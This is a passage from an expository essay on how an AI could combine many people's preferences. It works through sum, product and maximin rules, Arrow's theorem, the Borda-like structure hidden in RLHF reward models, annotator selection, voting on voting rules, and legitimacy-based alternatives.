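The researchers used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, each with four kinds of benefit and three respondents, which gave 216 answers in each version of the experiment. When participants saw only numbers, 116 answers (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum, while guessing would match each 33% of the time. Other participants saw charts in which the option with the highest product had the greatest volume, or the option with the highest sum had the greatest area, or both. In these versions, including the one designed to favour only the sum, between 67% and 76% of the answers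 matched the product and between 11% and 18% matched the sum.

The result with numbers alone is weaker than it looks, because many participants were probably struggling with the arithmetic. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers picked it. The charts largely fixed this, and the preference for the product became stronger. The word "compromise" may also have nudged people towards even splits, and they might have answered differently if asked which proposal does the most good. The study doesn't show that people generally favour protecting the worst-off, since Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the sum to maximin.

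The choice of rule matters more often in some problems than in others. The sum and product rules disagreed in about 17% of scenarios with random numbers between 1 and 101, but in only 89 of 12,600 cases (less than 1%) drawn from a well-known survey about self-driving cars. An AI making millions of decisions would still face many cases where the rules disagree.

This is good evidence against the idea that everyone would add preferences anyway, but much weaker evidence that an AI should multiply them. A majority of Americans may be wrong about fairness, as the 17% who favored the sum might argue.

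### Rankings without strengths

A designer who doubts that anyone can compare strengths of preference might use only rankings, as most elections do. Sen opened his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), by warning that a committee that tries to reflect all its members' wishes might easily produce an incoherent design, such as a centaur instead of a horse.

Majority voting works well on the original table. Ben and Cal both prefer C to each of the others, so C wins every vote by two to one. But suppose their rankings were these:

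| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

Ann and Cal prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so none beats both of the others. An AI could still get a winner by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, but whoever set the order could make any option win. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, the final winner is A, and if A meets C first, it is B.

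The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two people, and the rule has to turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can do this while meeting all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
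- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Despite the theorem, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking if the options lie along a line, such as from lower to higher taxes, and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. The choices facing an AI that runs an economy can rarely be arranged along a single line.

A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its requirements. The Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, gives up the second condition. A third option that nobody chooses can therefore change the winner, as it did when B came in three versions with slightly different front doors. Using strengths of preference also avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it brings back the comparisons that rankings were meant to avoid. Ignoring strengths is partly a moral decision too, because it lets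 a man's faint preference for C cancel out the opposing preference of a woman whom C would ruin.

### Owners, minorities and the people most affected

Designers may also have reasons to deliberately weight people unequally. Russell's slides list a "Somalia problem" among the difficulties of building one robot for many humans, presumably because a household robot that gave everyone equal weight would leave its owner's dinner uncooked to go and help someone in Somalia. Few people would buy such a robot. If Ann owns the AI and it gives her three times the weight of anyone else, A wins with 3.0, against 2.5 for B and 2.0 for C. If it gives her only twice the weight, B wins.

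Russell rejects the opposite extreme, an AI that works only to please its owner. The economist Robin Hanson, in a review titled *Russell’s Human Compatible*, objects to Russell's insistence that we can't allow such loyal AIs. Something between the extremes seems right for a household robot, just as a lawyer may favour her client but may not bribe a judge for him. Some loyalty can be defended even on impartial grounds, if everyone does better when people can rely on their own helpers. But it helps people who can afford a robot more than people who can't, and the right degree of loyalty depends on what owners owe to strangers.

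If several countries own an AI together, they might negotiate the weights. Critch and Russell hope that attractive terms for sharing an AI would make nations less likely to race to build their own. That is a good reason to negotiate, but the weights would then reflect how much trouble each country could cause by refusing, which is a poor measure of what its people deserve.

Another proposal is to give more weight to the people a decision affects most. If the scale already reflects how much everyone has at stake, this counts those stakes twice. The proposal makes more sense as a correction to range normalisation, which gave Hal's mild interest in a logo the same influence as Ann's strongest wish. Giving Hal a smaller weight would correct this, but the designer would have to decide how much smaller by comparing the strengths of their preferences, which normalisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

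When decisions repeat, the same minority may lose every time. Suppose the AI faces ten decisions like the one in the table. If it maximises the total, it picks C each time, and Ann ends with 0 while Ben and Cal have 10 each. If it always picks B, they get 4, 7 and 6. If it lets them take turns, picking A three times and C seven times, they get 3, 7 and 7. Either alternative lowers the total from 20 to 17.

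Many people would accept this drawback, and countries that give small regions extra seats in parliament have accepted something like it. The case is stronger when a group is small because of past killing, as with the Indigenous peoples in Seth Baum's example. But almost everybody belongs to some minority, so a designer who gives extra weight to speakers of a dying language but not to cricketers needs a view about which losses are unjust and which are bad luck.

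### Equal weights as a shared minimum

A defender of the aggregate-preference goal may reply that this difficulty is overstated. Nearly everyone, including utilitarians and their critics, accepts that no person counts for more than another, and most religions and constitutions contain the same principle. Giving everyone a weight of 1 could then be a minimal commitment that people already share, and an AI that relied on it would not be imposing one group's morality on the rest.

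Giving extra weight to the preferences of the programmers, or of the richest country, needs a justification that the people with smaller weights could accept. Most proposals for unequal weights don't have one, so equal weights are the sensible starting point for an AI that steers the whole world.

However, the shared commitment to equality is much vaguer than the rule it is supposed to support. The sum, maximin, the product, majority voting and a coin toss for the kidney all treat people equally in the sense that swapping two people's names would change nothing. Two people can agree that Ann counts for as much as Ben and still disagree about whether to choose B or C. Equality also doesn't determine the scales for measuring each person's preferences, and without those scales a weight of 1 has no definite meaning.

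Not everyone who believes in equal worth thinks a decision-maker should weigh everybody equally. Parents put their own children first, and most people would think less of them if they didn't. A patriot who wants his government's AI to put its citizens first may still believe that foreigners matter just as much. Some people, like Robbins's Brahmin, reject equal worth itself. They may be few, and they are surely wrong, but an AI that gives the Brahmin and the untouchable the same weight is still taking a moral position that the Brahmin rejects.

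## The aggregation rule inside training on human feedback

Companies that train chatbots already combine many people's preferences into one ranking, often without discussing the rule they use. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, called it the primary strategy of the leading AI companies for aligning language models with human values. (Russell is one of the co-authors.) It has three steps:

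1. Paid workers, called annotators, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, judging by a criterion such as helpfulness.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices.
3. They train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities:

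probability that an annotator picks Y over X = 1 / (1 + exp(X's score − Y's score))

Equal scores give Y a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 raises that to 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. An AI might use the same model of imperfect choice to study Ann alone, but here it is fitted to a whole crowd as if they were one person. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes a single true set of scores, which annotators report with some noise. If the annotators actually want different things, their disagreement still has to be resolved somehow into one set of scores.

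### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The Borda count gives each annotator's first choice 2 points, the second 1 point and the third 0.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Y wins, although 60% of annotators put X first. If Z had never been written, X would have beaten Y by 60% to 40%.

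RLHF also picks Y. With unlimited comparisons, and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, which runs roughly like this:

1. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can improve the predictions. Calculus turns this into an equation for each answer: the win rate that the scores predict for it, averaged over its possible opponents, equals its actual average win rate.
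2. The actual average win rate is the Borda count on a different scale. Y beats X with 40% of annotators and Z with 100%, and 0.4 + 1 is Y's 1.4.
3. All answers face the same pool of opponents, if meeting oneself counts as a tie. The predicted average win rate therefore depends only on an answer's own score, and rises with it.
4. So the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

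In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for Y, 0 for X and −1.24 for Z. These scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer Y to X, but only 40% do. The fit matches every answer's average, but only by getting this pair wrong.

Training can then magnify a small lead in score. Under ideal conditions, the chatbot's probability of writing an answer after training is proportional to its probability before training times exp(s × score), where s sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If s is 10, Y's lead of 0.31 multiplies the odds of the chatbot writing Y rather than X by more than 20.

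Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, and discard the size of the majority as noise. This produces a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. X wins under this rule because it beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the chatbot's answer.

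Neither rule is obviously fairer. Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, which critics say rewards blandness. Copeland gives the 60% their favourite and the 40% their last choice. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules each produce a different winner. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training builds in a voting rule even when the designers mean to stay agnostic about how to combine preferences.

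### Near-duplicate answers

Y and Z are next to each other in both groups' rankings, so Z could be a clumsier wording of Y. Z then helps Y win because Y easily beats it, just as the other front door colours helped B.

This reversal depends on annotators noticing the difference between Y and its paraphrase. If they split evenly between the two, X wins with 1.2 against 0.9 for each of the others. But even exact copies can change a result. Suppose the pool contains X, Y and W, and 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to W, and 75% prefer Y to W. X then leads Y by 1.2 to 1.15. Adding a second copy of W counts the win rates against W twice, which puts Y ahead by 1.9 to 1.8.

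A language model can produce dozens of versions of one answer, so the scores may depend on how many it happened to generate. Elections rarely have this problem on a large scale because candidates are people. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method of fitting scores is vulnerable to near-duplicates. They propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so answers in a crowded region count for less.

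The remedy requires measuring how similar two answers are, and people could reasonably disagree about that. A curt refusal and a refusal that includes a crisis line number might count as the same answer for one purpose and very different answers for another.

### How much satisfaction RLHF can lose

Even someone who thinks that an AI should maximise average satisfaction has a reason to worry about RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility a chatbot could have given people and the average it gives them. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, where β measures how reliably they pick the answer they value more. If people pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time,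 β is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people value one answer at 1 and another at 0, while the remaining 81% value the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. The first answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the second 0.08. At this level of reliability, the 19% almost always pick their answer and the 81% pick theirs about 61% of the time, so each answer wins half the comparisons. With one comparison per person, the data would look the same if the two answers' utilities were swapped, so no method could determine from the data which has the higher average utility.

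Gölz and colleagues prove that when β is 4.6 and there are many possible answers, no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, so average utility could be as low as 43% of what was possible. For RLHF without the penalty for straying from the starting model, their upper bound on distortion is about 5.5, which guarantees at least about 18% of what was possible.

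The penalty can greatly reduce average utility. Suppose 95% of people value an excellent answer at 1, a mediocre one at 0.2 and an odd one at 0, while the other 5% value only the odd one, at 1. The excellent answer appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as either of the others. The mediocre answer beats the excellent one 4.8% of the time and the odd answer beats it 5.9% of the time, so the odd answer gets a higher score than the mediocre one. If the chatbot almost never wrote the excellent answer before training, and the penalty stops it from learning to, it will favour the odd answer. The average utility is then about 0.05, whereas the mediocre answer would have given 0.19.

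In such cases, the distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. But the example depends on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the chatbot tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without that mismatch.

All these figures take for granted a common scale for everyone's utilities and a decision to add them up.

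### Alternatives to a single score

Scores can't represent a cycle like the one in the last section. Predicting its two-thirds majorities would require A's score to be 0.69 above B's, B's to be 0.69 above C's, and C's to be 0.69 above A's, which would put A 2.08 above itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse, because it distinguishes more answers and so can expose more cycles. In the paper's experiments, which included data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often gave the best fit.

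Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a chatbot whose answers would win at least half their comparisons against those of any rival that the training allows. For the cycle, that chatbot gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds 2.34 at the same β, with or without a limit on straying and however the pairs are drawn. No other method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per person.

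That is a strong result about the average, but it doesn't protect minorities. When one answer beats every other by a majority, a model trained with Nash learning without the penalty always gives that answer. In the first example, it would write X every time, as it would under Copeland's rule.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies other options, assuming that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of an answer. One option is to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group, but someone has to decide how much harm is too much. Another is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked at random. It gives nobody a reason to lie about what they want, and would produce X 60% of the time and Y 40%.

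Rules that favour equality also need better data. If each person makes one comparison, a 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart.

### When everyone agrees and the scores do not

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, a reward model that can score each answer separately will give the preferred answer the higher score. But real reward models calculate scores from features that answers share, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of features, training can produce a model that gives the unanimously preferred answer the lower score.

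Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the problem persists with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their parameters. In their polynomial example, two-thirds of the voters disagree with the other third about every pair but one, and the fit can get the one pair they agree on wrong. Pairs that are common or far apart have more influence on the fit, so it can get a pair of very similar answers wrong in order to match other pairs better.

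Scores computed as weighted sums do respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread evenly in all directions and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Even then, the scores may go against a consistent majority. These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common, and a mistake about two nearly identical answers may do little harm. Still, it is hard to describe a method as simply reporting what people want if it can overrule a preference they all share.

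### The annotators and their disagreements

Annotators directly influence the scores, which is roughly what having standing means under the aggregate-preference goal. According to Conitzer and colleagues, researchers have found annotators through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace Upwork, and the contractors Scale AI and Lionbridge. Most people affected by a chatbot have never done this work. Small children and animals can't do it, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest they might need proxies.

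Companies also select among the people who apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two well-known projects from 2022. OpenAI's researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers did not select for agreement and chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They also let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but this does not make the process neutral, because the different interpretations must still be reconciled in a single reward model.

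The best defence of RLHF is that the choice of aggregation rule matters little, because annotators mostly agree and their remaining disagreement is noise. If there is one true set of scores and people report it with random errors, Borda, Copeland and Nash learning all pick the same best answer. That assumption is reasonable for questions such as whether a medicine's dose is correct. Halpern and colleagues accept that RLHF has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree.

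Coyne notes that studies frequently find low agreement between annotators, and thinks vague instructions may be part of the reason. An annotator told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Clearer instructions would reduce that kind of disagreement, but they would not make people agree about whether a joke is offensive. High agreement would not settle that question either if the company had hired annotators because they shared its views.

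Dong and colleagues report a more technical defence, a 2025 result by Xiao and co-authors that RLHF does respect majorities if only one annotator judges each comparison. But one annotator's judgement is weak evidence of what a population prefers. Dong and colleagues also cite a proof that preference cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, though people who share many standards may produce far fewer cycles than people with arbitrary preferences.

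RLHF also differs from the goal of satisfying aggregate preferences. Its annotators judge answers, usually by a criterion someone else chose, and aren't asked how they would like the world to be. The chatbot learns to write answers that score well and isn't given the goal of satisfying humanity. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", which did not require them to represent anyone else. Coyne calls this the extension model, because annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for.

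In Coyne's other two models, annotators either provide evidence, such as evidence of a fact or of the community's standards, or have authority to decide because they represent the public. Each model calls for different annotators and a different treatment of disagreement. Discarding dissent as noise makes sense if the aim is to copy the designers, but it defeats the purpose of representing the public. Coyne warns that a company could present its training as the public's choice while keeping control of the result, and so appear less responsible for the harm its chatbot does.

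## Whether a neutral version is possible

The examples so far support a general argument that no version of the aggregate-preference goal is neutral:

1. Before an AI can act on the goal, somebody has to settle who counts, which of their preferences count, how to compare preferences between people (or whether to do without comparisons), and how to combine them.
2. Different settings lead to different actions, and the differences matter to the people affected.
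3. People's preferences don't select a setting by themselves, because they give no single answer until the settings are in place.
4. Facts and technical considerations rule out some settings, but the only grounds for choosing among the rest are moral, and people dispute them.
5. So whoever builds the AI takes sides on disputed moral questions.

Baum made a version of this argument based on three decisions that designers face: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI finds out each person's views), and aggregation (how those views are combined, including how their strength is compared). He was writing about people's ethical views more than their preferences, but the argument has the same structure. He also holds that designers can't delegate these decisions, because somebody has to set up whatever process would make them.

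### Why designers want to leave ethics to society

Baum considers three reasons for building an AI that follows society's combined views. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The abstention reason is that designers who would rather not work through ethical questions can leave them to everyone else. The wise-crowd reason is that many people's views lead to better results than one person's.

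The abstention reason fails if the argument is sound, because a designer who hoped to avoid ethics still has to decide about hens, copies and sadists. The procedural reason still holds in a weaker form. Baum thinks that following society's views can at most reduce how far designers impose their own. That reduction is useful, since a designer who only chooses how to count votes usually has less power than one who chooses the winner. But a designer who already knows Ann's, Ben's and Cal's ratings can choose the winner by choosing the rule.

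The wise-crowd reason depends on a standard for calling results better, and Baum points out that using the crowd's own views as that standard would be circular. A designer who appeals to the wisdom of crowds must therefore already have a moral view, and expects the crowd to come closer to it than she would alone.

That expectation usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and voters err independently, then the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions,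 and that a panel of moral experts could appeal to the same theorem. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, but many people favour voting on moral questions because they doubt that such questions have one.

### Conventions and coin tosses

An engineer might object that some settings are technical. If the AI adds up the ratings of a fixed list of people, multiplying every rating by ten or adding 1 to each doesn't change which option scores highest. Other settings depend on facts, such as which town will get the hospital. The argument should concede these cases, so premise 4 covers only the remaining settings.

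A setting is a convention if changing it never changes what the AI does, or if everyone is happy with any choice as long as they all make the same one, like driving on the left. The settings that changed the winner among A, B and C are not conventions in either sense, because Ann cares a great deal whether she gets A or C. Engineers can't always tell whether a setting is a convention by looking at it. Discarding the size of each majority before fitting a reward model changed the chatbot's answer, even though it had seemed like a convention.

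A designer could also pick a setting at random instead of giving a reason for it. Suppose she draws one rule from a hat that holds the sum, maximin and the product. B then has a two-thirds chance of winning and C has a one-third chance. If she leaves out the product, the chances are equal. So she still has to decide which rules go into the hat. She would presumably leave out a rule that serves only her company's chief executive, and her reason would be moral.

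### Agreement about survival

In the passage that Gardels reprinted, Russell remarks that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe. This suggests an objection to premise 2. If all reasonable versions of the goal agree about what matters most, people may be able to live with the remaining differences.

Different rules for aggregating preferences can agree about extreme outcomes. Suppose an option X would kill Ann, Ben and Cal, and each rates it at −10, below every other option. The sum, maximin and majority voting all rank X last, and so does a weighted sum with any positive weights. A designer worried only about extinction therefore doesn't need to choose between these rules.

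However, the agreement depends on whose preferences count. An AI that maximises total satisfaction for everyone who ends up existing would kill all three people if it could use their resources to create enough satisfied digital minds. Versions of the goal that count only existing people would forbid this.

Versions of the goal that treat extinction as terrible can still differ on how much to give up to prevent it. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 but costs everyone alive a thousandth of the value of their life. If only living people count, the cost is ten times the benefit, and the AI rejects the project. If future people also count at full weight, and there would be a hundred of them for each person alive today, the benefit is about ten times the cost, and the AI accepts it.

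Russell's remark is also only about catastrophes for humanity. An AI that settled the question of factory farming wrongly might do humanity no harm, but the mistake would still matter to anyone who thinks the welfare of hens counts morally.

Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties AI to some plausible version of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims at the best values for a whole society or the world. Russell's reply is a good defence of minimalist alignment. But an AI that only has to avoid disasters doesn't need to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. An AI that does aim to satisfy them must also choose between B and C, where reasonable versions disagree.

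A cautious designer could tell the AI to act only where all reasonable versions agree. The AI would then never choose among A, B and C, because each has won under some version with a serious defence. Whoever benefits from the status quo would keep that advantage. The designer would also have to decide which versions are reasonable.

### Handing the choice back to people

If designers shouldn't choose the settings, perhaps everyone else should vote on them, as people sometimes do when a country changes its electoral system. This may be the most natural way to keep the goal neutral, and it challenges premise 3 directly, because people's preferences about the settings would determine them.

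But a vote on the rules needs voters and a rule of its own. Choosing the voters raises the boundary problem again, and even if everyone agrees on the voters, choosing the rule is still a problem. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have to choose between the sum and maximin, and each rates a rule by the option it would select.

| | Sum (selects C) | Maximin (selects B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.7 |
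| Cal | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 0.4 |

If people choose a rule by adding up their ratings of the rules, they choose the sum, but if they apply maximin to the same ratings, they choose maximin. Holding an earlier vote on how to count this one wouldn't help, because the ratings would be the same, and so would the ratings in every vote before that.

This problem is worse in the example from Conitzer and colleagues, where 23 voters rank three options, here called K, L and M.

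| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | K | L | M |
| 4 | K | M | L |
| 9 | L | M | K |
| 4 | M | K | L |
| 2 | M | L | K |

The Borda count picks M, with 25 points against 24 for L and 20 for K. Instant runoff eliminates M, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, so K beats L by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time by majority vote. Here the majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, K's 12–11 majority over L, and L wins.

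Now suppose the same people vote on which of the three rules to use, ranking each rule by how much they like the option it elects. The table stays the same, except that each option is replaced by the rule that elects it. A vote held under any of the three rules then elects that same rule. If the voters instead compare the rules two at a time by majority vote, no rule beats both of the others, because Borda beats instant runoff by 15 to 8, instant runoff beats ranked pairs by 12 to 11, and ranked pairs beats Borda by 13 to 10.

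Using a voting rule to choose between voting rules can also lead to a different rule being chosen. In the earlier chatbot example, Y wins under Borda and X wins under Copeland's rule. If the annotators use Borda to choose between these two rules, it works like a majority vote because there are only two candidates. Copeland's rule then wins, because the 60% who prefer X vote for it.

Koray and Slinko (2008), in *Self-selective social choice functions*, discuss societies that have to choose their choice rule as well as an outcome, and ask whether a rule would choose itself. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, had already proved that among rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first, only a dictatorship always chooses itself. It does so because the dictator can always pick the rule that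 gives him what he wants.

### How three voters can end up with a dictator

Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies a slightly different case, in which people vote on yes-or-no motions, including motions to replace the current voting rule. Voters prefer whichever rule would put them on the winning side more often. Gafni reports an encouraging earlier result by the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson. They considered rules that require a minimum number of votes, from a simple majority to unanimity, and found that only simple majority is stable when each rule governs its own replacement.

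But the result changes when people can propose rules that favour some voters over others. Gafni proves that only a dictatorship is then sure to survive, at least if each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any motion, voters decide independently, and those who are indifferent between two rules may vote either way. Three voters are enough to show how this can happen:

1. Under majority voting, Ann, Ben and Cal are each on the winning side 75% of the time.
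2. Somebody proposes that motions should pass only if Ann and Ben both support them. Ann and Ben would still win 75% of the time, so they don't mind and might vote for the change. Two votes are enough to pass it.
3. Somebody then proposes that support from either Ann or Ben should be enough. They would still win 75% of the time, so they might vote for this as well.
4. Ann can now pass any motion alone. She passes one that makes her the dictator, and wins 100% of the time.

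If indifferent voters always kept the existing rule, majority voting would survive in this example. No other rule could let two of the three voters each win more than 75% of the motions, because any two of them disagree on half of the motions and one of them has to lose each time.

Whether a voting rule survives also depends on what people expect to vote on. Gafni finds that every reasonable rule can survive if voters share certain beliefs about future motions, but almost no rule survives under every possible set of beliefs. In a model where people vote on who may vote, and the electorate can range from one person to everyone, groups of very different sizes may each be stable. The final electorate can therefore depend on the initial one.

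### Whether the regress ever stops

The regress might still end, because people who disagree about outcomes may agree about procedures, especially if they don't know which decisions are coming. Millions of people accept election results when their side loses. If everybody accepted the same procedure for choosing an AI's settings, designers could start from it. Gabriel admits that votes on principles for AI raise "the prospect of regress", but hopes that public debate would win support for the proposals that hold up best.

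Using a procedure that everyone accepts is the most promising way to let people, rather than the designer, choose how their preferences are combined, and it may be enough for many ordinary decisions. It is less promising for an AI that steers the world, because people who accept majority voting for a parliament often reject it for their religion or their family. The designer would also have to decide who counts as "everyone".

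The AI could learn how people want moral questions settled and settle them that way, instead of holding a vote. But Ann might want to settle them by scripture, Ben by a vote and Cal by asking experts. To act on all three wishes, the AI needs a way to combine them. It could begin with provisional settings and revise them as it learned more. The starting point would not matter if every one led to the same result, but in this example it does matter, because if Ann cares only about getting her favourite option, a process that starts with her alone will never expand to include Ben or Cal.

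### Whether other goals avoid the problem

Baum argues that the difficulties with satisfying aggregate preferences weaken the case for having an AI follow society's views and strengthen the case for giving it a predetermined moral view. But he points out that a predetermined view requires many of the same choices. The designers of a utilitarian AI must decide whether to count future generations and digital minds, just as the designers of a preference-satisfying AI must. These choices may affect what the AI does more than the choice between the two goals. A self-driving car that counts future people, for example, may save energy under either goal.

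Asking experts to write the AI's rules involves similar steps. According to Steingrüber and Baum, the experts have to identify the relevant reasons in a given situation, measure their strength, and combine them into a verdict. Moral, legal and social reasons all matter, so the experts also need to know, for example, how to weigh rudeness against a small breach of the law.

Some goals avoid some of these choices. An AI with a rule against torturing people doesn't need a common scale for comparing the torturer's pleasure with the victim's pain. But the rule still has to specify whom it protects, and what the AI should do if it can prevent two people from being tortured only by torturing one.

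Defenders of the aggregate-preference goal are right that its rivals are not neutral either. Since no goal here is neutral, designers have to defend the moral choices in whichever one they pick. But the aggregate-preference goal's lack of neutrality doesn't show that a fixed moral theory would be better.

Gabriel argues that even if designers had found the true moral theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful AI as a fixed theory would impose their values on people who reasonably disagree.

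### From neutrality to legitimacy

Designers who give up on neutrality can still aim for legitimacy. A government is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its right to make a decision, even when they think the decision is wrong. Similarly, someone might dislike what an AI does but accept the way people chose its goal.

Steingrüber and Baum say this approach is appealing because designers can't justify building a moral view into an AI by showing that the view is correct. They may try to justify it politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say. Gabriel proposes three ways to find fair principles for AI despite moral disagreement.

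One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, and others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Rights against violence have wide support but don't determine which of many harmless goals an AI should pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. If A, B and C all respect Ann's rights, human rights may not help the AI choose among them.

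There is some agreement about AI in particular. Gabriel cites a review of 84 ethical codes for AI, which found that the codes converged on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But they differed on what these words meant and to whom they applied. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and people in Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

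Another proposal is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", the device Rawls used to find fair principles. People behind the veil don't know their own moral beliefs or place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and probably to leave room for human control. More tentatively, he suggests they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and perhaps insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

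The veil prevents Ann from choosing A just because she is Ann, but it doesn't settle how much risk a person should take. Somebody with an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cal has an expected rating of 0.33 under A, 0.57 under B and 0.67 under C. Harsanyi, who used a similar device, would pick C because it has the highest average. Somebody who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would pick B, because its lowest rating is 0.4 instead of 0. The dispute between the sum and maximin therefore returns as a dispute about how cautious people behind the veil should be.

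Gabriel's remaining proposal is to combine people's views fairly, ideally through voting and debate about the AI's basic principles. He thinks voting can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone cannot, because people have actually endorsed them. But holding a vote still requires deciding who can vote and what rule turns their votes into a result.

### Norms instead of preferences

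Contractualists would stop treating combined preferences as the AI's goal. They think people should negotiate norms for each kind of AI, like the rules of the road for drivers. Within these norms, one assistant could help Ann with her projects and another could help Ben with his. Ann and Ben wouldn't need to agree about how to live where Ann's actions have little effect on Ben.

This has two advantages. People can agree, without measuring anyone's utility, that assistants should not help with fraud. They can also change a norm that works badly more easily than they could change the goal of a single AI that runs everything.

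However, A, B and C affect all three people, so separate assistants cannot solve that problem. If a norm requires everyone's actual agreement, Ann can veto C, and Ben and Cal can veto A. If C is already in place, Ben and Cal have no reason to accept B, even though it may look like a good compromise.

Contractualists often appeal to hypothetical agreement instead. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for example, looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This protects Ann from a bad starting position, but someone has to judge which objections are reasonable. Ann may object that C leaves her with nothing, and Ben may object that B holds back two people for the sake of one. Both objections have some merit, and deciding between them requires a view about fairness.

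Contractualism and Gabriel's proposals also rest on the belief that people are free and equal, which Gabriel states openly. It is a good belief, but Robbins's Brahmin would reject it, and it doesn't tell designers how to treat hens, infants and future people, who can't negotiate or vote.

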